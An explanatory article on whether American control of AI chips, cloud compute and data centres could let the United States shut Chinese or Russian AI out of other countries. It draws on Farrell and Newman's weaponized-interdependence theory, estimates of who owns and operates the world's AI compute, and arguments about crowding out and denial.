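# US control of AI infrastructure and whether it can shut out foreign AI systems

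## What it would mean to block a foreign AI system

US control of AI infrastructure is the influence the American government can exert over artificial intelligence (AI) in other countries because American companies supply so much of what AI runs on. A handful of those companies own most of the world's AI computing power, operate many data centres abroad and sell the leading models that customers can reach only through the developer's own service. Whether the United States could use this influence to block Chinese or Russian AI in much of the world depends largely on what "block" means. The word covers several different acts, and a government that can easily do one may have almost no means of doing another.

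### The layers of the AI stack

An AI service depends on a chain of suppliers called the *AI stack*. Chips do the calculations. Data centres house and power the chips, and cloud services rent out their computing power (*compute*) over a network. Models, the trained programs that write text or recognise images, run on that compute. Applications such as chatbots and coding assistants let people use the models. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that a country can be strong in one layer and depend on foreign suppliers in another.

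The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration in most of these layers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index is the sum of suppliers' squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000, so a market with a single supplier scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The table gives the figures as of July 2026.

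| Layer or step | Who supplies it | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, by usage | Mostly American and Chinese developers | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | 63% (all three) | 1,410 |
| AI chips | Nvidia (US) | 86% | none given |
| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Making the most advanced logic chips | Factories in Taiwan | 92% | none given |
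| Joining logic and memory into one chip | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China | 99% | 9,804 |

The table has no row for applications because a great many firms make them, including the model developers. It also has no row for electricity because the difficulty there is a wait of about five years to connect a new American power plant to the grid, which no single firm's market share explains.

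American companies dominate chip design and cloud services, but the narrowest chokepoints in the table are in Taiwan, the Netherlands and China. An American attempt to cut off a rival's chips therefore needs the cooperation of foreign firms and, in practice, of their governments. In AI models, few single firms stand out, but two countries do. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample in 2025, and American ones released 68. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a state needs something close to a monopoly, not just market leadership, to control a chokepoint. Nvidia's position meets that standard, but America's position in models does not.

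Being cut off from an input also does more harm than paying more for it. A price rise adds to the cost of the product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a tenfold increase in its price would add less than one per cent. Without any gallium, however, a chip that needs it cannot be made.

### Training, running and withdrawing a model

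Developers make a model by *training* it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, software works through enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model whenever it makes a mistake. These strengths are the model's *weights*. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model also takes compute for every question a user asks, and the amount has been growing because, since early 2025, developers have got more of their improvements by letting models calculate for longer before they answer. A shortage of chips therefore makes it harder for a developer both to train a model and to serve customers.

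Blocking a model depends heavily on who holds its weights. The developer of a *closed model* keeps them on servers that it owns or rents. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back without ever holding the model, so the developer can withdraw access simply by refusing further requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what such a developer can do: monitor use, limit it, revoke a customer's access or discontinue the model.

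The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights as a file that anyone can download, copy, modify and run on their own machines without the developer's help or knowledge. The developer can take the file off its website and stop releasing new versions, but every copy already downloaded will keep working. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to rescind access or monitor use among the distinctive properties of such models. Running a copy still requires chips and electricity, and many people who use open-weight models rent access from a cloud company that hosts them instead of downloading them. That company can drop a model, though its customers can then look for another host that offers it.

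### Three senses of "block"

A government can *deny inputs* by keeping a rival from getting what it needs to build AI, especially chips and rented compute. The obvious example is American *export controls* on advanced chips, which require sellers to get a government licence.

A government can *exclude* a finished system from a market or a platform. China did this to American internet companies such as Google and Facebook, and raised domestic competitors in their place. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) observes that China could do so only by using state power in ways that are far harder for small states and liberal democracies. Those companies ran search engines and social networks, but excluding an AI model would be the same act.

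Blocking a system can also mean *disabling* one that people already use. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was switching off two of its models for all customers to comply with a US order.

These acts need different people to cooperate. Denying inputs works through chip sellers and cloud companies, and it does not directly affect models the rival has already trained. Excluding a system requires authority over the market. The United States has that authority at home, but to keep a Chinese chatbot out of Brazil it would need Brazil's agreement or the help of a platform that Brazilians depend on. Disabling a system requires a live connection controlled by someone the government can reach. An American closed model connects to an American company. A Chinese closed model connects to a Chinese company, so American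 officials could cut the connection only where the model ran on servers under American control. A downloaded copy on a locally owned server has no such connection.

### How a government reaches infrastructure abroad

Whether a data centre is "under American control" is a legal question as much as a physical one. International law recognises several grounds for a state to claim authority, and *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies two of them to data centres. Under the *territorial principle*, a state has authority over conduct on its soil or with substantial effects there. Under the *nationality principle*, it has authority over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. The nationality principle makes the *operator* important, meaning the company that runs a data centre or sells cloud services from it, whoever owns the site. Tech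 Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* gives two examples of laws that work this way. The US CLOUD Act compels American providers to disclose data in their control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad.

The remaining route is through the technology itself. American export-control law attaches conditions to chips and software that can still apply after they leave the country. Under the foreign direct product rule, these conditions can even cover certain goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considered it plausible that export-control law, the basis of the June 2026 order, also allows the government to restrict access to a model. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta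 and Wu divide control over compute in much the same way, according to where it is located, which country's companies own it and which country's companies supplied the chips.

Suppose Microsoft runs a data centre in Malaysia where a French insurer keeps its customers' records. Malaysia has authority over the site, and its police can enter with a warrant. The United States has authority over Microsoft and can order it to hand over data or, through sanctions and export rules, to stop serving a particular client. France can claim authority because the records concern people in France, and it can punish the insurer for mishandling them. If Alibaba ran the site instead, China would take the place of the United States, although American export rules might still cover any Nvidia chips there.

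Richardson and colleagues distinguish a claim of this kind from actual control. Whether a US order has any effect at a facility in Malaysia depends on how far the US government can enforce it, whether the company obeys, and what agreements the two countries have. A company with most of its staff and revenue in the United States has strong reasons to obey. But Malaysia could forbid it to comply, and the company would then have to break one country's law or the other's.

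### Weaponized interdependence

A government's authority over a company gives it little power over other countries if they can easily do without that company. Farrell and Newman's theory explains why countries cannot easily do without certain companies in some parts of the world economy.

The theory treats the economy as a network of *nodes* (banks, firms, computers) with ties between them. Farrell and Newman argue that important networks have become more concentrated as they grew, whereas the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected several centres to compete and the advantages of the early ones to shrink as others filled the gaps. New members tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. If the chance of being chosen were proportional to the number of existing ties, a bank with 200 ties would attract newcomers at ten times the rate of a bank with 20, and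 the gap between them would keep widening. Many services also become more useful as more people join them, and a central exchange costs less to run than many separate links. The result is a few *hubs* through which most traffic passes. Hubs last because a rival has to offer something better and also persuade a large number of users to move at about the same time. Many hubs are in the United States, partly because American firms led the relevant technologies when these networks took shape.

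A state with authority over a network hub can use it in two ways. The *chokepoint effect* is the power to cut others off from the network or penalise their use of it. The *panopticon effect* is the power to collect the information that passes through the hub. Either is stronger than an ordinary trade embargo because it lets the state interfere with dealings between two foreign parties. An embargo closes only the state's own market, so the target can still deal with everyone else.

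According to Farrell and Newman, the state must have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and the laws and agencies to use that jurisdiction. Where several states share the hubs, they may have to act together.

Their main example is SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, whose messages tell banks to move money across borders. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they wanted something faster than telex and partly because they feared depending on a competing system that a large New York bank was building. Nobody planned it as a tool of coercion. The banks put its headquarters near Brussels. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries in 2016, when it carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

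Governments saw early on that SWIFT's records had other uses. In 1992 an international body set up to fight money laundering asked for them, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury demanded the records by subpoena. SWIFT was based in Belgium, but it had trouble resisting because it kept a duplicate data centre in Virginia, which put the records of banks all over the world under US authority as well as Belgian. For years the Treasury secretly searched those records for the financing of terrorism, a clear example of the panopticon effect.

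SWIFT was used as a chokepoint against Iran in 2012. A US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. In March the European Union prohibited such services to the banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank. The loss was serious enough that Iran's foreign minister made reversing it a priority in the negotiations over the country's nuclear programme. Farrell and Newman attribute the cutoff to joint US and EU pressure and doubt that either side could easily have acted alone. What happened in 2018 complicates that judgement. The United States left the nuclear agreement and threatened new restrictions, and SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions despite the EU's objections, though it said publicly that it did so for the stability of the financial system.

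With the internet, only part of the second condition held. American companies ran its hubs, and American intelligence agencies drew on them heavily for surveillance. But the government had few legal means of forcing internet companies to cut other countries off. It had committed itself to leaving online business largely alone, and it believed that an open internet served American interests. In AI, export-control law gives the government some of the legal power it lacked over internet companies.

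Farrell and Newman also acknowledge limits to their theory. A state has nothing to seize where trade does not pass through hubs, as in the international oil market, which has many sellers. A model that people copy from one another's machines looks more like oil than like SWIFT. Using a hub as a weapon also gives its targets a reason to build their own. Farrell and Newman already saw signs of this in chips in 2019. The American decision to cut the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE off from its suppliers appears to have pushed the Chinese government to rethink its dependence on foreign chipmakers.

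## How much of the world's AI computing American firms control

American companies can serve as the kind of hub that Farrell and Newman describe only if a large share of the world's AI compute falls under US authority. Published figures for that share range from about half to more than nine-tenths, mainly because they measure different things. Some cover the chips that American companies own anywhere in the world, while others cover all chips located in the United States, regardless of owner. One study classifies data centres outside the United States by the operator's nationality. If Oracle installed its own chips in a rented data hall in Malaysia, they would count as American by owner and by operator, but as Malaysian by location.

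### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, publishes the most detailed ownership figures. It estimates that the five largest *hyperscalers* (companies that run very large cloud services and data centres), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google owns the most, with about a quarter of the world total, or some five million *H100-equivalents*, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

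An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI converts other chips by dividing the number of 8-bit calculations each can perform per second at full speed by the number an H100 can perform. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory and software, which also affect how much useful work a chip does. Huawei's chips, now the main source of compute in China by rated speed, may therefore do less useful work than their H100-equivalent count suggests.

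Few owners disclose how many AI chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates how much compute Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have shipped, then divides each designer's total among buyers. Google's and Amazon's chips are easy to assign because both companies kept the chips they designed through 2025. Nvidia's chips, which supply most of the world's AI compute, are much harder to assign. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one spends. Financial analysts estimate individual customers' shares. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue and Meta at 9.3%.

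Epoch AI then compared the analysts' figures with each company's spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales had stayed at about 11%, Nvidia products would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, just as Meta was investing heavily in AI. That seemed implausible, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

Hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's revenue understates their share of its chips, because big buyers pay less per chip. Suppose hyperscalers buy half of Nvidia's chips at a 10% discount. The average price across all buyers is then 95% of the full price, while hyperscalers pay 90%, so they get about 1.06 times as many chips per dollar as buyers overall (0.95 ÷ 0.90). With discounts of 5% to 10%, their share of chips would be about 1.03 to 1.06 times their share of revenue.

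Several of these steps involve guesswork, so Epoch AI runs its model many times with different plausible values and reports the middle result, along with a range that contains 90% of the results. The width of the range depends on what a company discloses. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, reports its chip counts and power capacity, so its range is narrow, at 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For the chips Google designs itself, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million. Some of these errors affect shares less than counts. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, the hyperscalers own more, but the world total is also larger, so much of the error cancels out in the 71% share.

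American firms also own part of the other 29%. CoreWeave holds about 4 percentage points of it, and the AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, holds nearly 3, which brings identifiable American ownership to about 78%. Chinese customers hold just over 5%. The remaining sixth or so probably belongs mostly to smaller cloud companies, some of them American. Nvidia attributes 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its marketing term for projects that build up another country's own AI capacity. It names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main customers.

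China's 5% share leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's charts show as a separate category of owner. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in breach of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's compute. Adding the median would raise China's share to between 8% and 9%, and adding the top of the range would raise it to about 13%. The hyperscalers' 71% would not change, because Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips came out of sales to other buyers, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies.

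It also leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, because Epoch AI credits rented chips to their owner. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tries to count all the chips that Chinese firms bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or rented overseas. Its April 2026 estimate is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk writer independently estimated how much compute China's models would need and reached nearly the same number, though both writers expected to be right only to within a factor of ten. ChinaTalk then thought that China rented more than a third of the total. In November, its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and put the rented share at about a fifth. Chinese companies rent some of this compute from American firms. Oracle's AI cloud customers include ByteDance, the Chinese owner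 of TikTok, and Oracle reportedly serves its Chinese customers from data centres outside China.

China's share of the world's AI computing can double depending on the unit used. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11% from Epoch AI's ownership database by measuring electrical power instead of calculations per second. The share is presumably higher by that measure because Chinese-owned chips need more electricity for the same work.

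### Where the chips stand

Estimates of the American share by location run from 54% to 93%. The lowest is a figure for worldwide compute capacity that Richardson and colleagues attribute to Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm. It covers large data centres in general, which also do other work such as storing photographs, streaming films and running company payrolls. A web compilation, *Global Data Center Distribution by Region and Operator*, also gives 54%, but as a share of sites (about 642 of the 1,189 large hyperscale data centres in early 2025). It puts the American share of all data-centre capacity, measured by electrical power, at only 44%. The compilation's figures don't isolate AI chips either.

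Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, tried to isolate AI sites in order to estimate emissions. They gathered public records on 9,946 data centres and found 181 with direct evidence of AI hardware or AI use. They then trained a model on the physical traits of such sites, including power capacity, rack density and cooling, to help identify others. The identified AI sites had 13.8 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, of which 9.2 gigawatts, or 67%, was in the United States. Announced building plans would raise the total to 48.5 gigawatts by 2030 and the American share to 73%. China would have 2.5 gigawatts, about 5%, which seems too low given its present holdings. This is probably because the method relies on public documents, so it misses more in countries that publish less.

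The same problem affects counts of large clusters, groups of AI chips wired together to work on one task. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The figure comes from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI compiled. Federal Reserve staff (2026) plotted Epoch AI's cluster data but included only verified Chinese systems, and told readers to treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound.

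Customs records can help estimate where AI compute is without finding each data centre. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a method from October 2026 that combines trade records with estimates of domestic production. By this count, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* reports Epoch AI's yearly figures, which show the United States receiving 60% to 63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received about 18% of the chips by number, but they were less powerful.

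Customs records are also incomplete. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Even so, 72% is the best available figure for AI compute, because it covers chips rather than data centres in general and does not depend on anyone in China announcing a site.

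The 93% figure is almost entirely unsupported. It comes from Payden & Rygel's *Data Center Deluge* (2026), an asset manager's weekly market commentary of 24 July, whose text gives no dataset or method. An Australian reprint, GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World*, gives the chart a title but no source. Adding up the large AI sites that are easiest to find would produce a figure like this. Epoch AI keeps a database of such sites, built from satellite images and permits, though it is unclear whether Payden & Rygel used it. Globaïa's *The Build-out* (2026) mapped 86 sites from the database, only three of them Chinese. By December 2026 the database had grown to 99 sites, and Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a range of 30% to 79%.

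The 93% figure cannot be right if the customs estimates are even roughly right. A cumulative share is an average of the shares in each period, so it cannot exceed the highest of them, which was 78%. A 93% share would also leave only 7% for the rest of the world, and legally bought and smuggled chips in China would account for all of that, leaving nothing for Europe, Japan, Malaysia or the Gulf.

### Who runs the data centres abroad

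Outside the United States, American authority over a data centre comes largely through the company that operates it. Richardson and colleagues searched public sources for 193 countries, ending in the third quarter of 2024, and found 775 existing or planned data-centre projects in 123 of them, with reported investment of about $360 billion. They did not count a company as an operator if it only lent money or supplied hardware. Few projects disclose how many chips they hold, so the researchers used reported investment as a proxy for compute.

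| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Host country's own | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | close to 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five projects, but those projects account for nearly half of the investment, so the average American-run project is about four times as large as the average of the rest. In 26 countries, all the investment traceable to an American or Chinese operator went to American ones. It all went to Chinese operators in eight countries, mostly in Africa and South Asia, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both.

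The table's main weakness is its bottom row, which covers the unidentified operators. If none of them is American, the American share of value is 48%. If all of them are, it is 84%. If they divide in the same way as the identified operators, which account for 64% of value, it is 75%. The true share is probably closer to 48% than to 84%, since projects backed by Microsoft or Amazon usually advertise it. The Chinese figure is too low as well. It includes Chinese companies' data centres inside China, where public information is thinnest, and the researchers expect it to understate what Chinese firms run.

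### Adding location and operators together

If *L* is the share of compute in the United States and *S* is the share of the remainder that American companies operate, the total within reach of US law is *L* + (1 − *L*) × *S*. With 54% for location and 48% for operators, that gives 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76%. The result changes with the location figure:

| Share located in the US | What the location figure counts | Total if US firms run 48% of the rest | Total if they run 56% |
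|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | Big data centres of all kinds, about 2025 | 76% | 80% |
| 67% | Power capacity of identified AI sites, 2024 | 83% | 85% |
| 72% | AI compute supplied since 2022 | 85% | 88% |

These totals are less exact than they look because each one multiplies numbers from different datasets. The 72% is a share of delivered chips, while the 48% is a share of dollars, including some for projects that may never open. The 48% also predates two years of very fast building. A dollar spent on an ordinary data centre buys far less AI compute than one spent on an AI data centre, which is a reason to prefer the 56% for AI projects, but that figure comes from a smaller sample with gaps of its own.

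The formula also treats China as if American companies ran about half of its data centres. They run almost none of its AI compute, and Epoch AI knows of no American hyperscaler that operates AI chips inside mainland China. A better calculation assigns 72% of compute to the United States, 10% to China and 18% to everywhere else, and applies the 48% only to the 18%. The American share is then 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.48, or about 81%. If every unidentified operator were American, it would be about 87%.

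The ownership figures provide a rough check because they do not rely on Richardson and colleagues' data. Identifiable American ownership is about 78% of the world's AI compute, not counting smaller American cloud companies. It is therefore reasonable to estimate that the United States can claim jurisdiction over roughly four-fifths of the world's AI compute, based on where it is located or who operates it. This estimate excludes the additional jurisdiction the United States claims, through its export rules, over Nvidia chips in buildings run by foreign companies.

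### Who uses the compute

Two of the best-known AI developers own almost none of the chips they depend on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading American labs were using in December 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

| Lab | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
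|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier. Google and Meta do not reveal how they divide their chips between their AI labs and the rest of the business, so the ranges for their labs are wide.

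Together the five labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip designers had sold roughly 20 million by then, but a chip can take months after its sale to start running in a data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if the delay was three months, and about 12 million if it was six. The labs' share would be 38% in the first case and 51% in the second. Epoch AI concludes that they probably used less than half.

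Much of the rest is used for purposes that get little attention in debates about AI rivalry. Meta and Google run large models that decide which posts and advertisements people see. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics also rent chips. An order to a hyperscaler about its AI chips could therefore affect many customers who have nothing to do with leading models.

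All these shares go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and that the world's total stock tripled in 2025. If the stock tripled again in 2026, the chips behind the 71% figure now make up a third of it. Ownership may also spread beyond the hyperscalers. Nvidia said that other customers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of Google-designed chips to own instead of rent. Anthropic's purchase would lower the hyperscalers' share, but the chips would still belong to an American company.

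### Concentration among firms and among countries

Market concentration varies widely between the layers of the AI stack, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, on which a monopoly scores 10,000. Chips score at least 7,396 from Nvidia's 86% market share alone, which is equivalent to a market with fewer than one and a half equal-sized firms. The cloud index that Akimitsu reports is equivalent to about seven equal-sized firms, and the one for model usage to nearly nine. Measured by which organisations release frontier models, the index for models was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to about twenty firms.

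Akimitsu's figures are somewhat low by design because they leave out the squared market shares of suppliers too small for the sources to name. The cloud index also uses revenue in place of installed compute, which can be checked against Epoch AI's ownership estimates. Google owns a quarter of the world's compute by those estimates, Meta owns roughly a tenth, and the other three hyperscalers share the rest of the group's 71%. Those shares put the ownership index between about 1,150 and 1,500, whatever the exact split. That range is close to the cloud index of 1,410, and both are below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration.

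But the five hyperscalers are all subject to the same government. If the index treats each country as a single supplier, America's 71% share alone contributes more than 5,000 points, or about 6,000 if CoreWeave and xAI are included, which raises the share to 78%. A customer who dislikes Amazon's prices can move to Microsoft or Google, but that doesn't help if Washington gives all of them the same order.

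China rivals the United States in AI models at a similar size, although American companies own many times as much compute as Chinese ones. Akimitsu's index for the organisations that release frontier models, calculated by country, rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, although the latest figure rests on only 23 models. Chinese organisations released more of the 2025 models than American ones did, so a high index does not necessarily mean American dominance. On the one platform that Akimitsu uses to measure usage, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about two-thirds of the activity in July 2026.

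## The argument that American reach could exclude Chinese and Russian AI

The United States can claim jurisdiction over about four-fifths of the world's AI compute, but that alone does not keep a Chinese chatbot out of a country like Brazil. The argument that Washington could keep one out rests on four premises.

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| American companies control most of the world's AI compute. | Other companies come to own and run a large part of it, especially outside China. |
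| American law can direct those companies, including abroad. | Courts overturn the orders, or companies obey a host country that forbids them to comply. |
| Rivals and third countries lack good substitutes. | Buyers get adequate chips, hosting or models with no American supplier involved. |
| Washington and the companies would accept the cost of exclusion. | Officials drop restrictions once companies lose sales or allies object. |

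If all four are true, the argument goes, the United States could keep rival AI out of much of the world. But they must all be true in the same place. A hospital in Kenya that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on servers it already owns has a good substitute, so the argument fails there, even if American companies run nearly all the rest of Kenya's AI compute.

Some of the premises are better supported than others. Four-fifths is clearly most of the world's compute. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order to suspend two of its models, so American law can at least bind an American company that runs its own service. It is more doubtful that the United States would accept the downsides. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for AI Diffusion, which limited exports of AI compute to most countries. Allies and American companies objected, and the Trump administration withdrew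 it four months later. Most of the published disagreement, though, is about substitutes.

The argument is almost entirely about China. Russia appears mainly as a country that American rules already restrict. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy*, for example, lists Russia with China, Iran and North Korea in the bottom tier of the Diffusion Framework.

Writers who think exclusion could work have three mechanisms in mind. In *crowding out*, American companies install their systems first and leave no room for Chinese ones. In *denial*, the United States withholds chips and services so that rivals fall behind. With *a decisive lead*, the owner of the most advanced AI can use it to stop others from building or using their own.

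### Crowding out

Egan (2025) makes the fullest case for crowding out in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Egan argues that customers can swap software and AI models fairly easily, but not data centres, which need enormous investments in buildings, chips and power. A country that lets American companies build its data centres is therefore likely to stay with American suppliers for decades. Egan would keep the largest clusters, which train the most advanced models, in the United States and its closest allies, and offer everyone else computing power somewhat below that level.

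Egan's main precedent is Huawei. The Chinese company had installed its 5G equipment in many countries before the United States and its allies recognised the security risk. BT, the leading British telecoms company, estimated that removing it would cost about $646 million over five years. Rural American providers were still removing theirs in late 2024, when Congress authorised another $3 billion to help them. Huawei still supplies about 30% of the world's telecoms equipment.

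The case shows that removing an incumbent is slow and expensive, but also that a government will pay to do it if it is worried enough. A government could come to worry about American data centres too. Chips are also less permanent than Egan's argument suggests. They make up most of the cost of an AI data centre and go out of date long before the building does, so the owner has to choose a supplier again every few years. Lock-in for decades is more plausible for sites and power connections.

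GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* lists ways to promote American AI abroad: government finance for foreign data centres, training and technical help, and trade agreements that favour American providers. Leicht argues in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* that the strategy works best while China is still building up production.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, want democracies to do the crowding out together. They modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries and found that construction speed matters most. A year's delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, while doubling the electricity price costs $441 million. The United States ranks second of the ten, after the United Arab Emirates (UAE). With a one-year delay it drops to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and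 India as well.

Losing sites to Finland would do little to weaken crowding out, because an American operator there would still be subject to American law. Losing them to Chinese operators would weaken it more, but the model doesn't include a Chinese competitor or test whether a country that hosts an American data centre would turn Chinese AI away.

The data centre market so far fits Egan's account. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 report that is otherwise sceptical of American lock-in, Chinese cloud companies have had almost no part in the global competition for AI customers. American AI companies spent ten times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. Huawei reportedly tried to export small numbers of AI chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but the threat of an American backlash stalled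 those plans.

Supplying a country's data centres does not necessarily keep Chinese models out of them. Most Chinese models run on Nvidia chips, so a country can fill its data centres with American hardware and use it to serve Chinese AI. Egan's own point that customers can easily swap models also implies this.

### Cheap models that are good enough

Many customers are already choosing Chinese models. Rhodium Group reports that in 2025 people downloaded Chinese models more than 2 billion times from Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models. That was 41% of all downloads, against 31% for American models. Downloads are a loose guide to use, since one company may download the same file many times and another may serve millions of people from a single copy. Low prices also give customers a reason to choose Chinese models. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for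 the Asia Society, puts the price of recent Chinese models at about a tenth of that of leading American ones, with performance within a few per cent at release.

A company can save money without giving up American models. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much, moving 56% of the work to it cuts the bill by about half (0.44 + 0.056 ≈ 0.5), and the hardest 44% can stay with an American developer. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase similarly sent its engineers' requests to Chinese open-weight models by default and kept more capable models for tasks such as planning. It nearly halved its internal AI spending while use grew.

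Rhodium Group also gives the best reply for the proponents. Companies pay most for the hardest work, where the leading American models are still ahead. Chinese developers earn little directly from models they give away, and some have begun to require larger commercial users to negotiate a licence. Customers can leave Chinese models as easily as they adopt them, so Chinese developers cannot lock them in either.

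That reply gives better reason to expect American companies to keep their revenue than to expect Chinese AI to be shut out. An American company can keep the most profitable customers while those customers use Chinese models for routine work. Crowding out would keep Chinese AI out of a country only if American models were also cheap enough for routine work or the government there banned the Chinese ones.

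### Denial

*Why America Wins*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues that compute will decide the contest between the United States and China. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%, and it expects those shares to hold through 2027 even with continued smuggling. By its estimate, Chinese companies pay about 60% more for compute than they would without export controls, and in 2025 they were spending about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips. At those prices, Chinese companies would get about a sixth as much compute as American companies (0.25 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 0.16).

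The fivefold American advantage in compute does not give any one company a fivefold lead. In the forecasters' scenario, China puts two-thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world total, into one national project, while the largest American project has 15% to 20% of the world total. The American project then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, and China stays three to six months behind through 2028.

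Their answer to the objection that China has more engineers is less convincing. In their model, multiplying the number of top researchers by 1,000 makes progress only 25 times faster, because researchers still have to wait for compute to test their ideas. They conclude that it would barely matter if China had two to four times as much talent. But a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If every doubling helped equally, each would speed up progress by about 38%, and a fourfold advantage would make it nearly twice as fast. They also argue, more convincingly, that research ideas leak between companies and countries so quickly that neither side can keep much of an advantage from talent.

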